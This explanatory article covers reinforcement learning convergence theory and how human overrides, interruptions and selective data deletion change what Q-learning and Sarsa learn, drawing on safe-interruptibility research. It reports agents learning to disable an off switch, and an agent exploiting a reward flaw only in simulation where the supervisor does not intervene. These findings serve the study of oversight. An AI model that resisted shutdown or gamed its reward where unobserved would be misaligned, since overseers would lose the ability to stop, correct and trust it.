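# Why reinforcement learning convergence guarantees can fail when human oversight shapes the training data

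## What the convergence theorems promise and where oversight enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it for robots, game-playing programs, recommendation systems and large language models. Much of the theory consists of convergence guarantees, which are theorems that, under stated assumptions, the agent's estimates or policy will approach a stated target as it gets more data.

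Human oversight means that people watch the agent and intervene by taking over the controls, stopping an episode, deleting a bad run, or grading only some of its outputs. These interventions change the data but not the learning algorithm, and most of the assumptions in the convergence theorems are about data. So a guarantee that holds without oversight can fail when people intervene, or the algorithm can still converge but to a different target.

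### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

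This example is simplified from one in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A warehouse robot is either inside or outside. Inside, it can sort boxes (reward 0.6, and it stays inside) or go out (reward 0). Outside, it can carry boxes (reward 1, and it stays outside) or go back in (reward 0). With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, carrying boxes forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and sorting forever is worth 6. A robot that starts inside and goes out to carry boxes gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it should go out.

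A Q-value is the expected discounted future reward after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. If that policy is the best one, the result is the optimal Q-value, written $Q^*$. For the robot, the optimal Q-values are 9 for going out, 8.7 for sorting, 10 for carrying and 8.1 for going back in. Sorting has a value of 8.7 rather than 6 because the Q-value covers sorting once and acting optimally afterwards. These four numbers are enough to determine the best policy, which takes the action with the larger value in each state.

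### Q-learning and Sarsa

The robot has to find those numbers without knowing $P$ or $r$. Two classic algorithms do it by keeping a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and adjusting one entry after each step. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big],$$

and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

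Here $\alpha$ is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, and $a'$ is the action actually taken next. Sarsa differs from Q-learning only in that it values the next state by $a'$, whereas Q-learning uses the best action available there, whether or not it is taken.

Suppose the robot's table is already correct, and the robot goes out and then, to explore, comes straight back in. Q-learning updates "go out" with 0.9 × 10 = 9, which leaves the entry unchanged. Sarsa updates it with 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which pulls the entry down towards the 8.7 for sorting, and possibly below it. The arithmetic would be the same if a supervisor had sent the robot back in.

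The policy that generates the data is called the behaviour policy. Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns about the behaviour policy, while Q-learning is off-policy and learns about a different policy.

### Why Q-learning converges

Imagine for a moment that the robot did know $P$ and $r$. It could then improve its whole table at once with the Bellman operator $T$:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q(s',b).$$

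This operator is a contraction: applying $T$ to any two tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. The rewards are the same in both updates, so they cancel. The maximums of two corresponding rows cannot differ by more than the largest difference between their matching entries, averaging over next states cannot widen a gap, and what remains is multiplied by $\gamma$. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that $T$ leaves exactly one table unchanged, which is $Q^*$.

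With the warehouse table at all zeros, the largest error is 10. One application of $T$ brings it to 9, the next to 8.1, and after 44 applications it is below 0.1. (After the first two, sorting still looks better than going out. The third puts them in the right order.)

The real robot cannot compute the sum over next states. It sees one next state per step and uses that in place of the average. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, describe Q-learning in the standard way, as stochastic approximation, which means solving an equation with noisy measurements:

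$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\big[(TQ_t)(s,a) - Q_t(s,a) + \text{noise}\big].$$

Each update is a step towards the table $TQ_t$, plus an error. If the error has mean zero given everything that came before, the errors cancel over many small steps and the contraction brings $Q_t$ to the fixed point of $T$.

The error averages zero only because the next state is drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a full proof that allows actions to be chosen in any way. Apart from coverage, its only condition on the sampling is that, given the current state and action, the next state follows the true transition probabilities regardless of earlier history.

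Regehr and Ayoub's argument also shows how the learner uses its log. They build an artificial decision process from the recorded steps. When action $a$ is taken in state $s$, this process goes to the most recent recorded visit to that pair and, with probability equal to the step size used then, replays its outcome. Otherwise it goes back to the visit before, and so on. The optimal values of this replay process exactly equal the current Q-learning estimates. Regehr and Ayoub then use a classic averaging theorem to show that the replay process's rewards and transition probabilities approach the true ones. By this theorem, a running estimate of the form $X \leftarrow (1-\beta)X + \beta\xi$ converges to the mean of the samples $\xi$, provided the samples are bounded and all have that mean. Q-learning therefore finds the optimal values for whatever decision process its log describes. If somebody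 has edited the log so that some outcomes of an action appear too seldom, the estimates approach the optimal values of a process in which those outcomes are rarer than in the real environment.

### Step sizes and visits

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the theorem in its usual form. The decision process is finite, with bounded rewards, and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. For every pair the step sizes satisfy

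$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

Then the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability one.

The step-size conditions, named after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, require the steps to add up to infinity and their squares to add up to a finite total. Steps of $1/n$ satisfy both conditions. If the steps have a finite total, as steps of $1/n^2$ do, the estimate can only travel a finite distance and may stop before it reaches the correct value. If the squares add up to infinity, as they do with a constant step size, the noise never dies away. Nanda and Chen show that in the constant-step case, the expected squared error falls quickly at first but then stays in a band whose width depends on the step size.

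These sums run over visits to the pair, not over time. An unvisited pair contributes no steps, so its sum cannot be infinite. As Regehr and Ayoub point out, the step-size condition therefore already requires infinitely many visits. But infinitely many visits don't guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose the step size is $1/t$, with $t$ counting all steps, and the robot tries some action only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It tries the action infinitely often, yet the step sizes add up to only 0.111…, and the estimate stalls. Keeping a separate counter for each pair fixes this. Without separate counters, exploration has to keep pace with the step sizes. *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) allows exploration to fade, but only if its lower bound is consistent with the learning rate.

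The exploration condition requires that every action be tried in every state infinitely often, or at some minimum rate. The warehouse example shows why this is needed. Suppose the robot starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and happens to sort first. The entry for sorting rises above zero while the entry for going out stays at zero, so the robot never leaves the building. Its estimate for sorting settles at 6, although the true value is 8.7, and nothing in its own data would reveal the mistake.

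Trying every action is still not enough for convergence if the agent can't keep reaching every state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes how an exploring agent that enters a group of states with no exit stays there, so it visits the states outside only finitely often. Many theorems exclude this by assuming a "communicating" process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy connects all the states, and they show by a counterexample that Q-learning can fail without this assumption.

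### What Sarsa needs

Sarsa's estimates depend on the actions that follow, so a theorem about Sarsa has to say something about how the agent picks them. The basic result comes from Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They require a policy that is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, or GLIE for short:

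1. the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often;
2. in the limit, with probability one, the agent takes only actions that are best according to its current estimates.

Under a GLIE policy, with the other conditions as for Q-learning and a communicating process, Sarsa's estimates converge to $Q^*$ and the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. The proof writes Sarsa's update as Q-learning's update plus one extra term,

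$$\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big],$$

the amount lost because the next action was not the best one. As the agent becomes greedy the term goes to zero, and Q-learning's contraction argument does the rest.

One GLIE rule picks a random action with probability $c/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. This probability goes to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over visits is infinite, and Singh and colleagues prove that this suffices for infinitely many tries of each action. Even with $c$ close to 1, however, a million visits to a state yield only about 14 random actions, and the next 14 or so take until the trillionth visit.

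If exploration never fades, the extra term never vanishes and Sarsa has a different target. Singh and colleagues show this for agents that choose each action with a fixed probability based on the rank of its estimated value, which includes agents that pick a random action a constant share of the time. Sarsa then converges to the best values attainable by an agent that must keep exploring at that rate. The best action for such an agent can differ from the best action for one that does not explore. In their three-state example, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 to an agent that does not explore. When half of all actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, so the second becomes the better choice. Taking future exploration into account can be sensible, because a robot that will keep making random moves should probably stay away from a cliff.

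*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) still calls the GLIE theorem the best known result for finding good policies with table-based Sarsa. It adds that nothing is known when the policy depends only on the current state. That claim seems too strong, given the theorem on persistent exploration.

### Which assumption belongs to which theorem

The asymptotic theorem for Q-learning establishes what the estimates converge to, but not how quickly. It does not require a stationary behaviour policy, so the agent may change its policy at every step, for any reason, as long as coverage and the step-size conditions hold.

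Theorems about the speed of convergence usually need stronger assumptions. In *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, Kearns and Singh derived the first finite-time rates for Q-learning. If the learner samples all state-action pairs equally often, a problem with $N$ states needs on the order of $N \log N$ transitions to reach a fixed accuracy. For a realistic exploration policy, they multiply this by a factor that depends on the policy's mixing time (roughly, how long until the agent's position is nearly independent of where it started) and on how often the policy visits its least-visited pair. If it never visits some pair, the bound is infinite. Both properties are defined for a fixed policy. Nanda and Chen report that most later finite-time analyses also assume a fixed policy, though they and a few others have results for policies that change.

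Even the computer-checked convergence proof covers only the stationary case. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to verify that Q-learning converges for one family of step sizes, under a fixed policy that can reach every state-action pair from every other without falling into a fixed cycle. He lists Sarsa and Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy as harder cases still to do. He undertook the project partly because proofs in this field are easy to get wrong, and he cites a peer-reviewed convergence result from 2012 that was false, according to its own erratum.

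All the Q-learning and Sarsa results in the table assume a finite Markov decision process, bounded or at least well-behaved rewards, and a separate stored value for each state-action pair.

| Theorem | May the behaviour policy change? | What the data must satisfy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, in the limit (Regehr and Ayoub) | Yes, in any way | Next states follow the true probabilities; infinitely many visits to every pair; step-size conditions | Optimal Q-values |
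| Sarsa with fading exploration (Singh and colleagues) | Yes, but it must be GLIE | As for Q-learning, and the next action becomes greedy in the limit | Optimal Q-values and an optimal policy |
| Sarsa with persistent exploration (Singh and colleagues) | Only as the ranking of actions changes | As for Q-learning, and fixed probabilities for each rank | Best values for an agent that keeps exploring |
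| Q-learning, finite time (Kearns and Singh) | No | Finite mixing time; a minimum visit frequency above zero | Near-optimal policy after a stated number of steps |
| Q-learning, checked in Lean (Zhang) | No | Every pair reachable from every other, no fixed cycle; particular step sizes | Optimal Q-values |
| Running average (used by Regehr and Ayoub) | Not applicable | Bounded samples that all have the right mean; step-size conditions | The true mean |

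The running average is part of the Q-learning proof, and it also matters whenever people estimate a system's quality from a sample of its outputs. It is more sensitive than the others to which data points are kept.

### Where oversight enters the data

An overseer can replace the agent's action with another: an override. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this by adding one function to the Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each action actually happening in a state, given the agent's policy. There are then two policies to keep apart. The intended policy is the rule by which the agent would choose actions if nobody intervened, and the executed policy is the rule that describes the actions actually taken. In the simplest case, which Orseau and Armstrong study, the overseer takes over in state $s$ with some probability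 $q(s)$, and

$$\text{executed} = q(s) \times \text{overseer's policy} + (1-q(s)) \times \text{intended policy}.$$

The behaviour policy is the policy actually executed, including any overrides. An override changes which action is taken but not the next-state probabilities for that action, so the asymptotic Q-learning theorem can still hold, provided enough of the agent's own exploration gets through. This reasoning does not cover Sarsa's extra term, which depends on the next action, and that action may now be the overseer's. This difference between Q-learning and Sarsa is the starting point for work on safe interruptibility, the property that repeated overrides do not teach an agent to avoid or seek them.

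Removing episodes does more harm than overriding them. Suppose an action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and a supervisor deletes half of the runs that paid 0. The remaining runs have a mean of two thirds instead of one half, and collecting more data in the same way won't correct this. This is selection bias, a systematic error that arises because whether a data point is kept or judged depends on its outcome. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

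Often the reward is itself a human judgement, and people have time to judge only some outcomes. The judged cases represent the rest if people pick them at random, but if they pick cases that look suspicious or are easy to grade, the average reward describes only those kinds of cases. A correction may be possible if somebody recorded the propensity, which is the probability that a given action was taken or a given item checked when the data were gathered. In practice, an overseer acting on a hunch doesn't record this probability.

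Overseers also check more where they have found trouble, so earlier results influence what gets sampled next. Averages from such adaptive data can be biased even when each check is fair. For example, if an auditor stops checking a category after a few good results, a category that was lucky early on keeps its inflated score, while an unlucky one gets further checks that correct it.

Oversight also changes over time. Supervisors get tired, come to trust the system, or are replaced by someone stricter. If this changes only the behaviour policy, the asymptotic convergence theorem for Q-learning can still apply, but the convergence rates that assume a fixed policy do not. If the graders' standards shift and the rewards change, the Markov decision process is no longer fixed, so there is no single $Q^*$ to converge to.

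### Three outcomes to keep apart

When an assumption fails, "the guarantee no longer applies" is true but not very informative. The learner still does something, and it matters what.

The estimates may never converge. If Sarsa runs in the warehouse under alternating strict and lenient supervisors, with each period several times longer than the last, its estimate for going out keeps shifting with the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt note that for some kinds of override, the equations that would define Sarsa's limit may have no solution.

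The estimates can also converge to the wrong target, settling on something other than the limit given in the theorem while training looks successful. This happened with the robot that never left the building and with the average of two thirds. The policy can still be right, because it depends only on how the actions rank. In the warehouse, though, going out beats sorting by only 0.3, so an error of that size in the wrong direction is enough to keep the robot inside.

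The remaining possibility is convergence too slow to matter, where the theorem holds and nobody will live to benefit. Nanda and Chen's analysis makes this precise. Averaged over the agent's visits, Q-learning shrinks its error not by the factor $\gamma$ but by

$$1 - d_{\min}(1-\gamma),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the frequency of the least-visited pair. If the warehouse robot acts at random, each of its four pairs gets a quarter of the visits and the factor is 0.975, so even with the largest possible steps the guaranteed error takes 28 updates to halve. If overrides cut one pair down to a single visit in 10,000 steps, the factor is 0.99999 and halving takes about 69,000. At $d_{\min} = 0$ the factor is exactly 1, and the contraction is gone.

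## When a human overrides the agent's actions

In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for carrying a box in dry weather and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing for that trip. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore stay inside and sort, although the people who set the rewards still think carrying matters more and intended the shutdowns only to keep the robot dry.

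Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to treating the intervention as part of the environment. When someone picks the robot up, its records show that carrying a box sometimes ends indoors with a reward of zero. Any competent learner will see this as a fact about the warehouse and take it into account. They therefore make the intervention part of the agent instead. The human sends a signal that makes the robot temporarily follow a different policy, such as going back in. The records then show that the robot went in, and the consequences of going in are unchanged.

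The executed policy at time $t$ is

$$\pi^{\text{exec}}_t(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{over}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

This is the earlier mixture of two policies, with the override probability $q(s)$ written as the product $\theta_t I(s)$. The intended policy is $\pi$, and the overseer's is $\pi^{\text{over}}$. $I(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the situation calls for an override (1 at the edge of a cliff, for example). The factor $\theta_t$ keeps the override probability below 1, so that the agent sometimes carries out its own choices, and approaches 1 over time.

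### What safe interruptibility requires

Take the history $h_t$ that the agent has gone through up to time $t$, overrides included, and suppose that the overrides now stop for good. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the expected discounted reward of the best possible policy from there, and $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ that of the intended policy. The intended policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule $I$ and every overseer's policy, some schedule of caps rising to 1 gives

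$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

with probability one. A weaker version asks only that the gap, averaged over time, go to zero.

The agent is therefore judged on the task as it would be without overrides, regardless of how much reward it receives while people keep stopping it or how long it takes to learn. An agent that already has the optimal policy and has stopped learning meets the definition trivially. The definition is harder to meet when people interrupt an agent that is still learning.

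Safe interruptibility is also narrower than what "interruptibility" means in current policy documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Safe interruptibility concerns only how repeated overrides affect learning, and does not guarantee that operators can stop the agent.

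### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An override doesn't change what follows from an action, so it can affect only which entries Q-learning updates and how often. Beyond the usual assumptions, Orseau and Armstrong therefore require only that the intended policy become greedy in the limit and that the executed policy, including overrides, still meet the exploration condition. The estimates then converge to $Q^*$ for the task without overrides, and the intended policy becomes optimal for that task. In the simplified warehouse with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of going out stays at 9 and the value of sorting stays at 8.7, however often the overseer calls the robot in.

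Sarsa reaches $Q^*$ only if its extra term, the loss from a next action that is not the best one, fades away. Under overrides it doesn't fade, because the next action may be the overseer's, and the overseer never becomes greedy. With $q(s') = \theta I(s')$, Sarsa's estimates go instead to the solution of

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[q(s')\sum_b \pi^{\text{over}}(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b) + (1-q(s'))\max_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

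These are the values of the executed policy. If $q$ depends only on the state, the right-hand side is a contraction, like the Bellman operator, so there is exactly one solution. Sarsa converges to that solution, but it is the wrong target.

If the overseer calls the robot in on half of its steps outside, the solution has a value of 6.24 for carrying and 5.4 for going back in. Being outside is worth the average of the two, 5.82, so going out is worth 0.9 × 5.82 = 5.24. Sorting is worth 6, so the robot stays in.

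To prove that the damage can be permanent, Orseau and Armstrong use an even smaller example, with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $a$ pays 1 and leads to the second state. There $a$ pays 1 again, but with probability $\theta$ the overseer forces $b$, which pays 0. Without overrides the agent should always take $a$, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If $\theta$ is at least 0.5, that same policy is worth at most

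$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} \;\le\; 1.75,$$

where the last term generously assumes a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking $b$ in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so Sarsa settles on $b$. Once its exploration has faded, it no longer enters the second state and no longer meets the overseer. It stays 0.2 short of the 2 that it could get if the overrides stopped, at every step, so Sarsa fails even the weaker definition.

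However, the agent calculates its reward correctly. While the overseer is present, the option worth 1.8 does yield more than the one worth 1.75. The 0.2 is a loss only if the task without overrides is the one people care about, as the definition of safe interruptibility assumes.

Safe Sarsa fixes this by keeping Sarsa's update rule but drawing the next action $a'$ from the intended policy, even if the overseer makes the agent do something else. Suppose the warehouse robot's value estimates are correct and an overseer sends it straight back in after it goes out. Ordinary Sarsa then lowers its estimate for going out. Safe Sarsa will almost always draw "carry" from the robot's nearly greedy policy, which leaves the estimate unchanged. Because Safe Sarsa's update does not depend on the override probability, the convergence proof for ordinary Sarsa applies, provided the executed policy still covers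 every state-action pair.

In principle, the property extends beyond small tables. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run such an agent. They leave open whether the property can also hold for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of through a table of values.

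### Overseers who react to the policy

So far the overseer has reacted only to the state. A real overseer may also react to how the agent tends to behave, for instance by testing it in a simulator before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action model covers this case because the function that gives the probability of each executed action, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, takes the whole intended policy $\pi$ as an input. The same function can describe the effects of a worn-out motor, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on small hardware.

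An ordinary Markov decision process allows three equivalent definitions of a learner's objective, but they are no longer equivalent when something modifies the learner's actions.

One objective is reward maximisation, which means finding the policy with the highest expected reward given the actions that are actually executed. Methods that optimise this directly, such as evolution strategies, favour whichever policy earns the most reward under the overrides, and that policy may avoid or mislead the overseer.

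Another is Bellman optimality, the equation behind Q-learning. $P_A$ doesn't appear in it, so its solution is $Q^*$ for the task without modifications. This extends the earlier result on Q-learning to overseers who react to the policy in any way, again provided the executed actions cover every state-action pair infinitely often.

The remaining objective, which underlies Sarsa, is to find a policy that is greedy with respect to its own Q-values. Langlois and Everitt point out that this is ambiguous, because those Q-values depend on a next action, which could come from either the intended or the executed policy. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the intended policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and converges to $Q^*$. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its Q-values correctly predict what will happen after the current step, including overrides. But it picks the current action as if that action were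 certain to be executed.

Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem for Empirical Sarsa is that if the equations have a solution, it is the only one, and the estimates converge to it. This is true when overrides depend only on the state, but not always when the overseer reacts to the policy. For example, a robot at a junction picks hall A or hall B, and in either hall it can work for a reward of 1 or wait for 0, after which the day ends. The overseer staffs the hall that the robot's policy favours, and in the other hall makes it wait nine times out of ten. If the policy favours A, going to A is worth 1 and going to B is worth 0.1 (ignoring discounting), so favouring A is correct. The same reasoning applies if the policy favours B. Both tables of value estimates therefore solve the equations, and early luck decides which one the robot ends up with. The proof fails here because it uses the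 same distribution of next actions for the current estimates and for the target, although that distribution depends on the table.

There may also be no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9:

- action 1 pays 2 and ends the episode;
- action 2 pays −2 and ends the episode;
- action 3 pays 1 and returns to the same state.

The overseer steps in only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, and then forces action 2. A greedy policy never picks action 2, so suppose it picks action 3 with probability $\alpha$ and action 1 otherwise. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the overseer never steps in and action 3 is worth $2 + 0.8/(1-0.9\alpha)$. That is more than 2, so a greedy policy would pick action 3 with certainty, which contradicts $\alpha < 1$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the next action will be action 2, so action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8.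 A greedy policy would then pick action 1, which contradicts $\alpha = 1$.

This example is a problem for the equations but not for a learner that explores. An agent that explores at all never picks action 3 with certainty, so this overseer never acts, and the estimate for action 3 climbs to 10. A more realistic overseer can keep the policy from converging. Suppose the overseer steps in whenever action 3 is more than 90% likely, and then forces action 2 nine times out of ten. The overrides pull the estimate for action 3 down when it is above 2 and stop when it falls below 2, which lets it recover. With shrinking step sizes, the estimate settles at 2, but the intended policy keeps switching between actions 1 and 3 forever. An engineer who watched only the Q-values would think that training had converged.

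### Is it a matter of on-policy and off-policy?

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a small grid must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables this interruption, but reaching it requires a detour. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so it gets the most reward on average by pressing the button. They trained two neural-network agents for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not press it.

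Leike and colleagues attribute the result to that difference. They argue that off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible because the behaviour policy does not affect what they learn, while on-policy algorithms lack this property but can sometimes gain it through a simple modification.

Langlois and Everitt reply that the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict how an algorithm responds to overrides. They count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy and never takes a maximum, yet it reaches the same result as Q-learning. This disagreement is partly about definitions. If "on-policy" means learning about the policy that generates the data, then Virtual Sarsa becomes off-policy as soon as anyone overrides the agent. But their other example holds under either definition, since Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies both learn about the executed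 policy and behave differently. The equation that the algorithm solves does predict the outcome. For methods based on Q-values, the deciding factor is which next action the update uses.

Langlois and Everitt tested reinforcement learning algorithms with a supervisor who reacts to the agent's policy. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. The reward for doing the task as intended is 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function adds 1 in either case. Before the agent acts for real, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy.

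Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw in the reward function, but the supervisor stops them each time, so they average −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa also exploits the flaw, but in the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and averages 0.6. Doing the real task as intended would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt still argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best ones to have, because their cheating is visible and so reveals that the reward function is wrong.

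A one-step experiment isolates Empirical Sarsa's failure to account for modification of the current action. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favours actions that the policy is unlikely to choose. In 100 runs, Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa put all their probability on the action with reward 1, so they received that reward only about 2% of the time and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, behaved differently from the others, and Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

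Finally, Langlois and Everitt reran the off-switch grid along with another environment from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to the gold. The agent gets a reward of 5 for the whisky and 50 for the gold, but after drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt made the whisky grid smaller and biased the random moves away from the gold. They report 15 runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, though their appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million.

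| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa) | One drawn from the intended policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | The one executed | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right. Convergence in the off-switch grid could also be too slow to be useful. A step size of one over the number of visits satisfies the theorems, but with it the estimates took extremely long to reflect the reward lost to a permanent interruption. Langlois and Everitt instead used a constant step size of 0.1, which the theorems don't cover, and in individual runs Virtual Sarsa then went back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone.

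### Which action goes in the log

Rainbow's indifference to the off switch depended on a small code change. During an interruption, the agent may choose "left" while the environment executes "up", which keeps the agent in place. Leike and colleagues had to make sure that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up" rather than "left".

The reason is that Q-learning finds the optimal values for whatever decision process its log describes. If the log records executed actions, it describes the original task. If it records intended actions, the overrides become part of the environment, with transition probabilities

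$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = (1-q(s))\,P(s' \mid s,a) + q(s)\sum_b \pi^{\text{over}}(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

and rewards mixed in the same way. In the warehouse, with the overseer calling the robot in on half of its steps outside, Q-learning on this log values going out at 5.24 and sorting at 6. These are the same numbers as Sarsa's, and the robot stays inside. This is the rain problem again. Q-learning is safely interruptible only together with a log of executed actions.

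Langlois and Everitt suggest that a designer could log the executed action for the off switch and the intended action for the whisky, so that Q-learning handles both correctly. This requires the modification to depend only on the state and the policy's action probabilities in that state. If it depends on a supervisor's tests of the policy in a simulator, no set of transition probabilities can represent it.

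Engineers face the same choice with shields, which are programs that automatically replace unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, learn from the executed action. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for treating the proposed action as if the agent had executed it. They argue that the agent can then get stuck proposing unsafe actions it expects to bring high rewards. When the shield replaces an action, their own method updates the executed action's value as normal and also updates the rejected action's value towards a target of zero. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have. They prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values for an agent restricted to the allowed actions. This target differs from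 $Q^*$, but it is sensible if the shield will stay on after training.

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a safety filter typically moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares learning about intended actions, with the filter as part of the environment, and learning about executed actions, with the filter as part of the policy. It proves that the best achievable value is the same either way. This is consistent with the warehouse example, where the choice of log reversed the ranking, because in both of the paper's versions the next action also passes through the filter, so neither learner ignores it.

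The two versions differ in how easily the agent learns. The filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward and the agent can't tell from it how to improve. Markgraf and colleagues found that this did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. With suitable corrections, such as a penalty for the distance between the intended and executed actions, that version could match or beat the other.

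It seems wise to record both the agent's chosen action and the executed action at every step, because recording only one of them determines in advance whether the agent can learn to ignore its overseer.

### When the agent should take notice

Leaving overrides out of the agent's value estimates makes sense for an off switch because the interruption usually reflects other people's needs. The robot in the grid has to stop so that it doesn't collide with warehouse workers, and the reward it loses by stopping is no measure of whether its route was good. If that loss affected the robot's value estimates, the robot would have an incentive to disable the switch. Leaving overrides out also makes sense when a supervisor is present only during training, because the agent shouldn't learn to rely on someone who won't be there later.

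The whisky differs from a human override because the agent's own choice causes the loss of control, the loss lasts, and no overseer intends it. Q-learning values the state after drinking as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold, because it assumes the agent can follow the best policy. A robot that learned this way would have no incentive to protect its own motors. The equations represent both an off switch and a broken motor as a difference between intended and executed actions, so the designer has to distinguish between them.

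An override can also signal that the agent was doing something wrong, and many robotics methods train the agent to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why avoiding interventions is not enough on its own. In its lunar lander example, the supervisor steps in when the craft descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to minimise interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Avoiding interventions leads to good behaviour only if the supervisor intervenes against nearly all other behaviour. The paper proposes keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, and proves that this never increases the expected rate of interventions.

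An overseer may want an agent to prepare for interruptions without resisting them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it won't do that if it acts as if no interruption will ever come. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

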